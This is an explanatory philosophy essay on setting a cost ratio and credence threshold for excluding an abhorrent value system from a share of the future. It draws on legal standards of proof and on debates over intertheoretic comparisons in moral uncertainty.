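# Comparing Moral Theories to Set a Cost Ratio for Excluding Value Systems

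## What is a cost ratio for excluding a value system, and what does it require?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good, rather than about the facts. People who must act while morally uncertain often need to weigh one possible mistake against another, and the two may be mistakes according to different moral theories. Weighing them requires an intertheoretic comparison, which is a claim about how large a difference on one theory is compared with a difference on another. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such comparisons make sense. The case considered here is a group of people who must divide the long-term future among competing value systems and decide whether one of those systems is too abhorrent to receive any share.

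A value system here means a set of values together with the people or agents who hold them. One example is a movement that would use its share of the future to found societies with a caste bred to serve and to enjoy serving. The people dividing the future could make a mistake by excluding this movement or by including it. Wrongful exclusion denies a share to a value system that deserved one, while wrongful inclusion gives a share to one that is in fact abhorrent.

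There is no reason to expect the two errors to be equally bad. A cost ratio, R, can account for the difference by dividing how bad wrongful exclusion is by how bad wrongful inclusion is. Someone who thinks excluding a deserving value system is ten times worse than including an abhorrent one has an R of 10, and should be quite confident that a value system is abhorrent before excluding it. The confidence required can be calculated from R.

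### From the ratio to a threshold

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Let p be the credence that the movement is abhorrent, so that 1 − p is the credence that it is legitimate. Excluding it is a mistake only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost of excluding is (1 − p) times the cost of wrongful exclusion. Including it is a mistake only if it is abhorrent, so the expected cost of including is p times the cost of wrongful inclusion. Exclusion is the better choice when

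p × (cost of wrongful inclusion) > (1 − p) × (cost of wrongful exclusion).

Dividing both sides by the cost of wrongful inclusion gives p > (1 − p)R. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + R) > R, and so

p > R/(1 + R).

The right-hand side is the exclusion threshold.

| Cost ratio R | Exclusion threshold | Credence in legitimacy that is enough to block exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 10 in 11 |
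| 1 | 0.500 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |

Raising the cost ratio from 10 to 100 moves the threshold in the middle column by only eight percentage points, but it cuts the maximum doubt at which exclusion is still justified by a factor of about nine.

Each "cost" in the formula is a difference between two outcomes. The cost of wrongful inclusion is how much worse it is to include an abhorrent system than to exclude it, and the cost of wrongful exclusion is how much worse it is to exclude a legitimate system than to include it. Both differences have to be positive. If excluding were better even when the system is legitimate, it would be better in either case, and there would be no threshold to find.

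### The rule in legal decision theory

The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed the same formula for jury verdicts in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process", with conviction in place of exclusion and guilt in place of abhorrence. Ligertwood (1976) explains in *The Uncertainty of Proof* that, under this formula, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt times the disutility of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the disutility of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, and if the two are equally bad, it is 1/2. Ligertwood doubted that the formula describes the criminal law, where the standard of proof stays fixed whatever the consequences of the verdict, but this doubt does not affect the arithmetic.

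William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This sets a minimum for the cost ratio. If ten escapes are better than one wrongful conviction, and the harms of escapes add up, then a wrongful conviction is more than ten times as bad as a single escape. Teichman (2018) quotes versions with higher numbers, including one with a hundred guilty people and one from Maimonides with a thousand. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi treat such pronouncements by American courts as estimates from which a numerical standard of proof follows, and urge judges to give juries the number.

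A threshold of 0.91 need not produce errors in the ratio the maxim mentions. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, points out that the same threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. Because the maxim mentions numbers of people, it is easy to misread as a target for how many errors of each kind a court should make.

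A made-up example shows why. Suppose the threshold is 0.909 and we must decide whether to exclude each of 1,000 value systems. Suppose also that our credences are accurate, so that 95 percent of the systems we give a 0.95 credence of being abhorrent really are. If half the systems have a credence of 0.95 and half have 0.05, the rule produces 25 wrongful exclusions and 25 wrongful inclusions. If 900 have 0.95 and 100 have 0.05, it produces 45 wrongful exclusions and 5 wrongful inclusions. That is nine times as many wrongful exclusions as wrongful inclusions, roughly the reverse of what R = 10 might suggest. If half have 0.95 and half have 0.85, it produces 25 wrongful exclusions and 425 wrongful inclusions. Every decision in all three cases was right given R = 10.

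The threshold for excluding a value system depends on the costs of the two errors, so setting it requires comparing how bad they are. An error ratio can't replace that comparison, because it only compares how many errors of each kind occur, which takes no common scale of badness.

In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe (1971) gives an example of how a juror could derive the costs, then criticises it. The juror assigns 1 to the best outcome, convicting a guilty person, and 0 to the worst, convicting an innocent one. The juror then values the other two outcomes by comparing them with gambles. If the juror would be as happy with the certain acquittal of an innocent person as with a 2/3 chance of the best outcome and a 1/3 chance of the worst, that acquittal is worth 2/3. Suppose the same method gives the acquittal of a guilty person a value of 1/2. The cost of a wrongful conviction is then 2/3 − 0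 = 2/3, and the cost of a wrongful acquittal is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so R is 4/3 and the threshold is 4/7.

Two of Tribe's criticisms carry over to value systems. One is that the cost of an error may depend on how strong the evidence was. Convicting an innocent person on thin evidence seems worse than convicting one whose guilt looked virtually certain, and excluding a deserving movement on a hunch seems worse than doing so after long inquiry. Tribe thought this could leave the model with no single threshold. DeKay shows that there is still one threshold if the costs vary linearly with the credence, though the simple formula may no longer give it. The net advantage of convicting is then a quadratic function of the credence that is negative at 0 and positive at 1, so it crosses zero only once between them.

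The other criticism concerns who sets the costs. A juror who hopes that the accused is guilty may let that hope influence the standard of proof, so Tribe would have lawmakers fix the standard in advance for the whole legal system. The temptation is presumably stronger for people dividing the future, if they hold value systems of their own and every exclusion leaves more for the rest. This is a reason to set R before looking at the claimants.

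### When only the facts are uncertain

In Tribe's example, one person ranks all four outcomes by one set of values, so the four numbers are on the same scale. The juror is unsure whether the defendant committed the burglary but is assumed to be sure that burglary is wrong.

Decision theory is easiest to apply when only the facts are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A will almost certainly relieve the complaint without curing it. One of B and C is a perfect cure and the other is lethal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If death is valued at −100, a cure at 100 and partial relief at 90, then B and C each have an expected utility (the average of the possible values, weighted by probability) of 0,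 and A has 90, so Jill should prescribe A. These values all come from a single view of what matters, the patient's health, and Jill is uncertain only about what the drugs will do.

Exclusion can work the same way. Suppose that everyone dividing the future accepts one ethic, under which a servant caste is tolerable if its members are truly content and abhorrent if they are miserable. The only open question is which they would be. If the badness of each error under that ethic is 40 for wrongful inclusion and 8 for wrongful exclusion, then R is 0.2 and the threshold is about 0.17. Doubling both numbers, to 80 and 16, leaves R and the threshold unchanged. These numbers require comparing one group's losses with another's, as a juror must compare the harm to a wrongly convicted prisoner with the harm to the next victim. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for *Session 13*, on Kaplan's article, list such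 interpersonal comparison among the formula's assumptions, but a single ethic can include a view about how to make it.

Now suppose everybody knows that the servants would be content. Some of those dividing the future still think that breeding people for servitude is an outrage, and others are not sure. No further fact about the movement will settle the matter. This is moral uncertainty, and it makes the cost ratio difficult to set.

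### Theory A and theory L

The standard vocabulary comes from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020). A decision-maker has some credence in each of several moral theories, which may be complete systems, such as a form of utilitarianism, or only partial views about the options at hand. Each theory assesses the options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Where a theory has enough structure, numbers can represent its choiceworthiness on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences on this scale are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, does not change the theory.

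MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each option's choiceworthiness over the theories, weighted by credence, and picking the option with the highest average. This is Jill's reasoning with moral theories in place of drugs. Much of the rule's appeal is that it accounts for how much is at stake. If an option is slightly better than the alternative according to a theory with 51 percent credence, but a grave wrong according to a theory with 49 percent, choosing it seems reckless. The rule requires the theories to be unit-comparable, meaning that a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory is some definite number of times as large as a difference on another.

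Let theory A be the theory on which the movement is abhorrent, and theory L the one on which it is legitimate.

| | Exclude | Include |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10 | 0 |
| Theory L | 0 | 10 |

Each row is in its own unit, so the equal tens can't yet be compared. Treating the units as the same gives an R of 1 and a threshold of one half. Rewriting theory A's row as 1,000 and 0 doesn't change the theory, but the same calculation then gives an R of 0.01 and a threshold below 1 percent. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change R, because only the differences within a row count. The rule therefore needs an exchange rate that converts one theory's unit into the other's, but it doesn't need a common zero.

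Suppose one unit of theory L is worth x units of theory A. Excluding then has an expected choiceworthiness of 10p in A's units, and including has 10x(1 − p). Excluding has the higher expected choiceworthiness when p > x/(1 + x), which is the threshold formula with x in place of R. The cost ratio in this example is therefore the exchange rate between the two theories, and setting R at 10 means claiming that one unit of L is worth ten units of A. Some philosophers deny that such an exchange rate exists.

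The closest published work on this problem concerns criminal law. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Criminal Law*, Barry and Tomlin consider legislators who are unsure whether some conduct, abortion in their example, is wrong. The legislators risk either criminalizing something innocent or failing to criminalize something grave. Barry and Tomlin suggest that the principle of proof beyond reasonable doubt, along with Blackstone, may indicate the relative weight of these two wrongs, insofar as both moral theories accept the principle. They expressly set aside whether the theories share a common scale, so their method needs a cost ratio as an input, and the source of that ratio remains to be found.

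They also show that the table in the standing example assumes each theory condemns what the other requires. Much of the writing on criminalization is about when the state may criminalize conduct, and seldom about when it must. If it never must, then no theory counts declining to criminalize as wrong, and the smallest doubt is enough to rule criminalization out. The same is true of exclusion. If theory A merely permitted people to exclude the movement, the cost of wrongful inclusion would be zero, and no credence short of certainty would justify exclusion. If theory L merely permitted people to include it, the cost of wrongful exclusion would be zero, and any credence in theory A would justify exclusion.

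"Legitimate" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the movement's values are the true morality. Theory L is then the movement's own doctrine, under which service within a hierarchy might be one of the best things in a life, and the cost of wrongful exclusion is the value that doctrine assigns to all the societies that never came to exist. Or it may mean that a tolerant morality would admit the movement. Under Theory L, the doctrine is then mistaken, perhaps badly so, but its followers still have a right to a share, and the cost of wrongful exclusion is the injustice to them. On this second reading, A and L could be two versions of the same liberal outlook that differ over where toleration stops.

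The tens in the table fit either reading, but the credences will probably differ between the two. Someone might give the doctrine a 1% chance of being true and a 40% chance of being tolerable. On the first reading, the two theories also don't cover all the possibilities, because a doctrine can be false without being abhorrent, so treating 1 − p as the credence in theory L is a simplification.

The size of the ratio R strongly affects how often people would exclude a value system on moral grounds. In *Punishment and Moral Risk*, Kolber (2018) applies the 95 or 99 percent confidence often associated with proof beyond reasonable doubt to the moral commitments behind retributive punishment, as well as to the facts of the case. Kolber argues that hardly anyone could reasonably be that sure of even one of those commitments. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to an R of 19, and 0.99 to an R of 99.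 With ratios this high, people who are honest about how contested ethics is would almost never exclude a value system on moral grounds, while with an R of 1 they might do so often. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in theory A should exclude the movement if a unit of L is worth fewer than four units of A, and include it if a unit of L is worth more.

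## Why is there no obvious common unit for the two errors?

According to a short argument, the two theories themselves don't determine how many units of theory A one unit of theory L is worth.

Wrongful exclusion is a loss only according to theory L, and wrongful inclusion is a loss only according to theory A, so finding R means dividing a number from L by a number from A.

These numbers come from how each theory ranks options, including gambles. Suppose that on L, giving the movement half its share for certain is as good as a 70 percent chance of the full share and a 30 percent chance of nothing. If L's ranking of gambles also satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, then half a share is 70 percent of the way in value from exclusion to full inclusion. The numbers 0, 7 and 10 represent this, but so do 0, 70 and 100, or 5, 12 and 15, because L's ranking doesn't fix the zero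 or the unit.

A's ranking does the same for A. Neither ranking relates one theory's unit to the other's. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory contains a rate for trading happiness against virtue, because each gives one of the two no value. The same holds if L is the movement's doctrine, which values service highly, and A is a theory on which such service has no value.

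R can therefore take any positive value without any change to either theory. In the table, A's numbers stay at 10 for excluding and 0 for including, while L's numbers grow.

| Theory L: exclude, include | Cost ratio R | Exclusion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0, 100 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 0, 1,000 | 100 | 0.990 |

All three rows describe the same theory L. Someone with 0.95 credence in theory A would exclude the movement using either of the first two rows but include it using the third, even though their moral beliefs are the same in each case.

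MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary unit argument and point out that it assumes choiceworthiness is nothing more than a theory's ranking of options and gambles. Kilograms and pounds are arbitrary units too, but a definite number converts one into the other because both measure mass. If choiceworthiness is also a quantity in its own right, as MacAskill and colleagues believe, there may be a true exchange rate between A and L. The argument would still show that nobody can work out R from the two theories' rankings.

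### Differences and levels

R only requires the theories to be unit-comparable. It uses differences between each theory's numbers, so a constant added to all of one theory's numbers cancels out. The claim "Including the movement is worse, if A is true, than excluding it is, if L is true" is not about R, because it compares how bad two options are in absolute terms. MacAskill and colleagues call theories that allow such claims level-comparable.

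This cancellation requires p to be the same whichever option people choose. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, notes that levels would matter on an "evidential" version of expected choiceworthiness, where choosing an option can be evidence about which theory is true. Suppose people suspect themselves of prejudice, so their credence in theory A would be 0.6 if they learned they had chosen to exclude the movement and 0.7 if they learned they had chosen to include it. Adding 500 to L's numbers would then raise the expected choiceworthiness of exclusion by 200 but that of inclusion by only 150. MacAskill defends the causal version, which ignores this evidence and so needs only an exchange rate between units.

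### The sceptics

Some philosophers have concluded there is no such exchange rate. James Hudson wrote in 1989, as quoted by MacAskill and colleagues, that hedging is "quite impossible for the ethically uncertain agent". Hedging means giving some weight to a theory one thinks is probably false, because of what is at stake if it is true. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that trying to compare how much importance rival theories attach to an act is "ultimately meaningless and fruitless", and that people should follow whichever theory they find most likely. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of that policy in 2014. John Broome takes a slightly weaker position in *Climate Matters* (2012), that comparisons are almost always impossible, even between theories as similar as average and total utilitarianism.

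If Hudson and Gracely are right, the claim that wrongful exclusion is ten times as bad as wrongful inclusion is meaningless when the two errors belong to different theories, so it can be neither true nor false.

In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), Hedden argues that there is no principled reason to prefer one choice of units to another and, more radically, doubts that we need a theory of what to do under moral uncertainty at all. On this view, what people ought to do does not depend, in any important sense, on their uncertainty about fundamental moral facts. The people dividing the future ought to exclude the movement if A is true and include it if L is true, whatever their credences in the two theories. This would eliminate both the ratio and the exclusion threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find this hard to accept, because people have to decide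 somehow and can rely only on their uncertain beliefs.

The sceptics' complaint is that moral theories lack a non-arbitrary exchange rate. As Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, this is different from lacking a master scale on which every moral theory could be placed. Pounds and kronor have an exchange rate although there is no international currency into which both must first be converted. Moral theories typically don't include an exchange rate, and having some credence in each of two theories doesn't commit anyone to a rate. A person can be 60 percent confident in A and 40 percent confident in L and have no view about R without being inconsistent.

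The currency analogy also suggests why an exchange rate between A and L is hard to find. The rate between pounds and kronor comes from people trading one for the other, but there is no market where people trade units of A for units of L.

The problem arises even between similar theories. Utilitarianism gives everyone's gains in wellbeing equal weight, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. MacAskill and colleagues ask whether prioritarianism is utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off or with less concern for the well off. If utilitarianism gives every gain a weight of 1, and prioritarianism gives gains for the badly off twice the weight of gains for the well off, the prioritarian weights could be 2 and 1, or 1 and 1/2. Both pairs produce the same prioritarian ranking of options, but the first makes every prioritarian stake twice as large.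 If the relative size of the stakes is unsettled by a factor of two for theories this similar, it may be unsettled by far more for A and L.

### Comparisons that seem plain

However, people often compare the stakes of different moral views. MacAskill and colleagues think it is obviously true that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights like ours than if they don't, and this claim compares two moral views. They also describe Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. We easily understand how her view has changed.

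A sceptic can say that these remarks are only about rank. Perhaps Laura used to rank stealing from corporations as a little worse than jaywalking and now ranks it near assault. Ranking an act as worse than before doesn't require comparing the units of two theories.

MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Sophie, who is fairly unsure whether animals have rights. She thinks it more likely than not that ordering factory-farmed chicken is slightly better than not ordering it. It still seems that she shouldn't order the chicken, because she might be doing something seriously wrong for a small benefit. Ranks can't explain this judgement. It depends on one possible loss being much bigger than the other, so it makes sense only if the stakes are comparable.

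This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons are never possible, but it helps less with the movement. The clearest examples change one moral belief and leave the rest of a person's outlook unchanged. A and L might be related in this way if they are versions of the same liberal outlook that differ on where toleration stops. If L is the movement's own doctrine, they may have no such shared background. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018) defends precise comparisons against the sceptics, but only within classes of theories that share strong enough principles.

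Comparisons in ordinary language are also imprecise. Even if everyone agreed that wrongful exclusion is "much worse" than wrongful inclusion, R could be 5, 50 or 500, which would set the threshold for exclusion at 0.833, 0.980 or 0.998. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in theory A should exclude the movement if R is 5 and include it if R is 50.

### Comparing utility between people

Economists have long faced a similar problem in comparing people's preferences. Suppose one neighbour wants a hedge cut down and another wants it kept. Each neighbour's preferences between gambles determine a utility function, but again the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Adding their utilities doesn't settle which option is best overall, because multiplying one neighbour's numbers by ten can change which option has the higher total, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

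In the parallel that MacAskill and colleagues develop, theories take the place of individuals, choiceworthiness replaces utility, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness replaces maximizing the sum of everyone's utility. People usually count equally, whereas theories count in proportion to credence, but this difference is easy to handle. Another difference is that a single decision may involve some theories on which the size of a loss can be measured and others on which it can't. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individuals' preferences, generally assume the same kind of information about everyone.

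The analogy fails where it would be most useful. As Hedden points out, we have evidence about people besides their preferences. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we can reasonably think they are suffering about equally. We have no such physical or behavioral evidence for comparing moral theories.

Andrew Sepielli has suggested that blame might serve a similar purpose, so that if two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, we can treat the reasons against it as equally strong on both. Hedden objects that theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons. One theory might imply that nobody ever deserves blame, because nobody has the right kind of free will. Theory A could imply this and still imply that including the movement would be a catastrophe.

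The two comparisons also differ in whether the losses are real. Both neighbours exist, so whichever of them loses will suffer a real loss. But at least one of A and L is false, so at least one of the two losses in R is hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what could make it true that one such quantity is bigger than the other.

MacAskill and colleagues note one advantage of dealing with theories rather than people, which is that voters can lie about their preferences but a theory can't misreport its choiceworthiness. The people dividing the future get only part of this advantage. A value system includes the people who hold it, and if they are asked how bad exclusion would be on their doctrine, they have a reason to exaggerate.

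### Theories that only rank options

So far, A and L have each had a loss of a definite size in their own units, but some theories don't provide even that. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is one of them. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. Gambles can't be used to measure the gaps, because Kant's ethics violates an axiom the method depends on. The axiom requires that, for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

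R takes its numerator from L and its denominator from A, so it is undefined if either merely ranks options. An exchange rate wouldn't help, because a ranking has no units to convert. For that reason, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls the lack of units the hard problem and the lack of an exchange rate the easy one.

The same paper expresses doubt that a purely ordinal theory could ever be credible. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school. But it couldn't represent the bombing as much worse than either gift, or the smaller gift as only slightly worse than the larger. This seems right, and it suggests that most theories worth taking seriously measure, at least roughly, how much better or worse one option is than another.

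For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of available options that rank below it minus the number that rank above it. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and selects the option with the highest total.

They illustrate it with a judge, Julia, who believes that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. She has 35 percent credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then the retrial, then acquittal; 34 percent in one that ranks the retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 31 percent in one that ranks acquittal first, then the retrial, then conviction. Conviction is the option most likely to be best, but it scores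 only −0.60, and acquittal scores −0.08. The retrial scores highest, at 0.68, because no theory ranks it last.

Another advantage of the rule is that becoming more confident in a theory never makes the result worse by that theory's standards, which isn't true of many other voting methods. So growing more confident that the movement is abhorrent could never change the decision from excluding it to including it.

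If excluding and including are the only options, the Borda rule gives exclusion a score of 1 on A and −1 on L, and gives inclusion the opposite scores. Exclusion wins when p is above one half, so using the rule is equivalent to setting R to 1, whatever A and L are.

Adding options can change the threshold. Suppose people could also exclude the movement and confiscate everything it already owns. If A ranks this between exclusion and inclusion, and L ranks it last, exclusion's total becomes 2p and inclusion's becomes 2 − 4p. The threshold drops to one third, even though confiscation never wins. If the third option is instead to give the movement a double share, which L ranks between inclusion and exclusion and A ranks last, the threshold rises to two thirds. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the Borda rule is sensitive to how one divides up the options. For exclusion,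 this means that whoever writes the list of options can influence the threshold.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that giving ranked options evenly spaced numbers treats ordinal theories as cardinal, as if they specified how much better one option is than another. The Borda rule does produce a decision, but its implied R of 1 comes from the rule, not from either theory.

### Absolute prohibitions

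Other theories have the opposite problem, because they seem to imply losses too large to measure. Suppose that, under theory A, giving an abhorrent value system any share of the future is wrong regardless of the benefits. We could represent this by making the cost of wrongful inclusion infinite. R is then 0, so any credence in A above zero requires exclusion. If L instead contains an absolute right to a share, R is infinite and only certainty in A justifies exclusion.

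If both theories are absolute, R is infinity divided by infinity, which has no value. MacAskill and colleagues think something like this is unavoidable once infinities are allowed, because a reasonable person will have some credence, however small, in theories that absolutely forbid each option. The expected choiceworthiness of every option is then undefined. (The broader worry that small credences in high-stakes theories will take over our decisions is known as fanaticism.)

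An absolute prohibition can also be represented lexically, without using infinity. A lexical representation gives each option a pair of numbers and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. Under A, including the movement might count as a loss of 1 in the first number. R then depends on where L's loss goes. If it goes in the second number, A's prohibition always takes priority and R is effectively 0. If it is a loss of x in the first number, R is x.

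MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing one's credence between such placements. Let q be the probability, given L, that its loss belongs in the first of these places. Exclusion then has an expected cost of (1 − p)qx there, and inclusion has an expected cost of p. The cost ratio R is therefore qx, which is 1 when q = 0.2 and x = 5. This removes the infinity, but people must now choose values for q and x, which neither theory contains.

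A bounded representation keeps every loss finite by limiting how good or bad things can get. Suppose the total value of saving lives approaches 1 but never reaches it, while admitting one abhorrent system is a loss of 2. Then no number of lives saved can justify admitting it, so the prohibition holds when people know what they are doing. Given an exchange rate, R is also finite.

However, successive losses have to shrink to stay within the limit. Suppose admitting the first abhorrent system is a loss of 2, the second 1, the third 1/2, and so on, while wrongful exclusion is always a loss of 2 in the same units. R is then 1 for the first system, 2 for the second and 4 for the third, and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.667 to 0.80. Each abhorrent system already admitted would make it harder to justify excluding the next. By the third, saving enough lives would even outweigh the prohibition.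 MacAskill and colleagues mention this odd dependence on the past as a serious problem for bounded theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why saving one person should matter less because others have already been saved.

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating an absolutist theory as merely ordinal and applying the Borda rule, which gives an R of 1 when there are two options. The same prohibition in theory A can therefore lead to an R of 0, 1 or almost any other positive number, depending on how we represent it.

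### Theories that leave options unranked

A theory can also fail to rank some options at all. Perhaps the freedom of the movement's followers and the dignity of its servants both matter according to theory A, but there isn't always a fact about which matters more. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* represents such theories with ranges of numbers, and compares this to giving the latitude of Chile, where the most accurate answer is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south.

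Suppose we had an exchange rate that put the badness of wrongful exclusion at 10 and that of wrongful inclusion anywhere from 2 to 50. R then ranges from 0.2 to 5, and the threshold from 0.167 to 0.833. Under one natural rule, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, one option ranks above another only if it does better on every way of filling in the missing numbers. People should then exclude the movement if their credence in A is above 0.833 and include it if their credence is below 0.167. In between, neither option ranks above the other.

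The gap can be much wider, as in an example from MacAskill and colleagues. Someone is 99.99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01 percent credence in a theory on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. They can either save a hundred lives or prevent a headache in somebody else. Saving the lives is obviously better, but the rule can't recommend it, because the second theory allows preventing the headache to have a value of a trillion. If the two considerations in theory A were incomparable to this degree, the slightest credence in A would leave exclusion and inclusion unranked. MacAskill and colleagues avoid such results by rescaling the theories to have equal variance, which brings in a measure of size from outside the theories.

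Theories that leave people free to choose cause a related difficulty. Hedden describes a theory under which you may either give $1,000 to charity or keep it, but if you give it, you should give online rather than by slow post. Keeping the money would need the same number as giving online, since you may do either, and also the same number as giving by post. But giving online needs a higher number than giving by post, so no set of numbers works. Theory L could have this structure if it left people free to include or exclude the movement but required them to hand over any share promptly. A cost of zero for wrongful exclusion would represent L correctly if excluding and including promptly were the only options, but not if people could also include the movement late.

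## Can shared content or our own judgements fix an exchange rate?

We can't work out from the rankings of A and L how many units of one theory a unit of the other is worth, so a cost ratio has to draw on something else. Philosophers have tried using the content of the theories and our judgements about what to do when we don't know which theory is true. If something is equally good or bad according to both A and L, it could serve as a common unit. Our judgements might reveal an exchange rate that we already use.

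### Matching theories where they agree

Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that we look for two options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories. In 2009 Andrew Sepielli proposed a way to find them. Suppose that, on both theories, the gap in value between the first and second of three options is twice the gap between the second and third. Sepielli inferred that each gap is then the same size on both theories. The options on which the theories agree form a "background ranking", and the exchange rate that equates these gaps across the theories also applies to all other options.

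MacAskill and colleagues show that this method contradicts itself. Their example compares utilitarianism with a form of prioritarianism on which the value of a life is the square root of the years lived. Annie and Betty are both 16 and will live another nine years if somebody saves them. Both theories agree that saving Annie instead of neither is as big an improvement as saving both instead of only Annie. Each improvement is 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian ones. If Annie and Betty are both 64, the theories still agree that the two improvements are equal. Each is still 9 on utilitarianism but is now √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

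Suppose theory A is this prioritarianism, with a loss of 10 from wrongful inclusion, and theory L is utilitarianism, with a loss of 90 from wrongful exclusion. An exchange rate based on the 16-year-olds would give an R of 1 and a threshold of 0.50, while one based on the 64-year-olds would give an R of 0.54 and a threshold of 0.35. Sepielli dropped the proposal in 2010 because of such inconsistencies.

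The problem is much worse for average and total utilitarianism. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and on the average view it is the mean. The two views rank outcomes the same way whenever the population size is fixed, so we could match them at any population size. In a world of N people, giving one person an extra unit of wellbeing raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N. Treating these increases as equally good makes one unit of average wellbeing worth N units of total wellbeing, and nothing in either theory determines which N to use.

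A second movement wants to use its share to create as many people as it can. Admitting it would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. These figures are from an example of Hedden's that MacAskill and colleagues quote. Here A is average utilitarianism, on which this would be a disaster, and L is total utilitarianism, on which it would be a great success. If average happiness starts at h, wrongful inclusion lowers average happiness by h/2, and wrongful exclusion forgoes 24 billion × h/2 − 6 billion × h = 6 billion × h in total happiness. R is therefore 12 billion divided by N.

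| Population at which the theories match (N) | Cost ratio R | Exclusion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 0.9999999999 |
| 6 billion | 2 | 0.667 |
| 24 billion | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 10^100 | 1.2 × 10^−90 | 1.2 × 10^−90 |

If the two theories are matched at a population of one person, total utilitarianism nearly always determines the outcome, and people should admit the movement unless they are almost certain of the average view. If they are matched at 10^100 people, even a tiny credence in the average view is enough to exclude the movement. Even a smaller change, from matching at the population before the movement arrives to matching at the population afterward, lowers the credence needed for exclusion from two thirds to one third.

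Even with the match fixed, population growth changes which theory has more at stake. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, consider adding one person whose life is worth living but whose wellbeing is below the average. On the total view, this improves things by that person's wellbeing, however many other people there are. On the average view, it makes things worse, but by less as the population grows. So for any fixed exchange rate and any nonzero credence in the total view, the total view prevails over the average view once the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for extinction risk and space settlement. A match at 10^100 people avoids this only because no realistic population is that large.

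MacAskill and colleagues think it is a mistake to reject an exchange rate simply because it lets one theory dominate. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad than it seemed. Similarly, more may be at stake if total utilitarianism is true. This is a fair reply to complaints about domination, but it doesn't help us choose between a match at one person and a match at 10^100.

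### Theories that share a value

*Intertheoretic Value Comparison* makes a more modest proposal. Tarsney looks for a value that both theories recognise for the same reasons, rather than for ratios that happen to coincide, and claims only that this works for some pairs of theories.

In Tarsney's main example, Clara is certain that we should bring about the best outcomes and that pleasure is good, but uncertain whether beauty is also good in itself. On one theory, only pleasure counts; on the other, both do, with a rate for trading one against the other. Clara has no doubts about how good pleasure is, so a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both theories. She can then use the second theory's rate to measure beauty in units worth as much as a unit of pleasure. An option's expected value is the pleasure it produces plus the product of its beauty and her credence in the second theory.

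The same method works for the servant-caste movement if happiness has the same value on A and L, and the two differ only in that servitude is bad in itself on A. Suppose that admitting the movement would produce 100 more units of happiness than excluding it. Wrongful exclusion then loses 100 units. If the servitude is as bad on A as losing 150 units of happiness, wrongful inclusion is a net loss of 50, so R is 2 and the threshold is 0.667. If the servitude is as bad as losing 1,100 units, the net loss is 1,000, so R is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.091. Both ratios come from the exchange rate between servitude and happiness that is already part of A.

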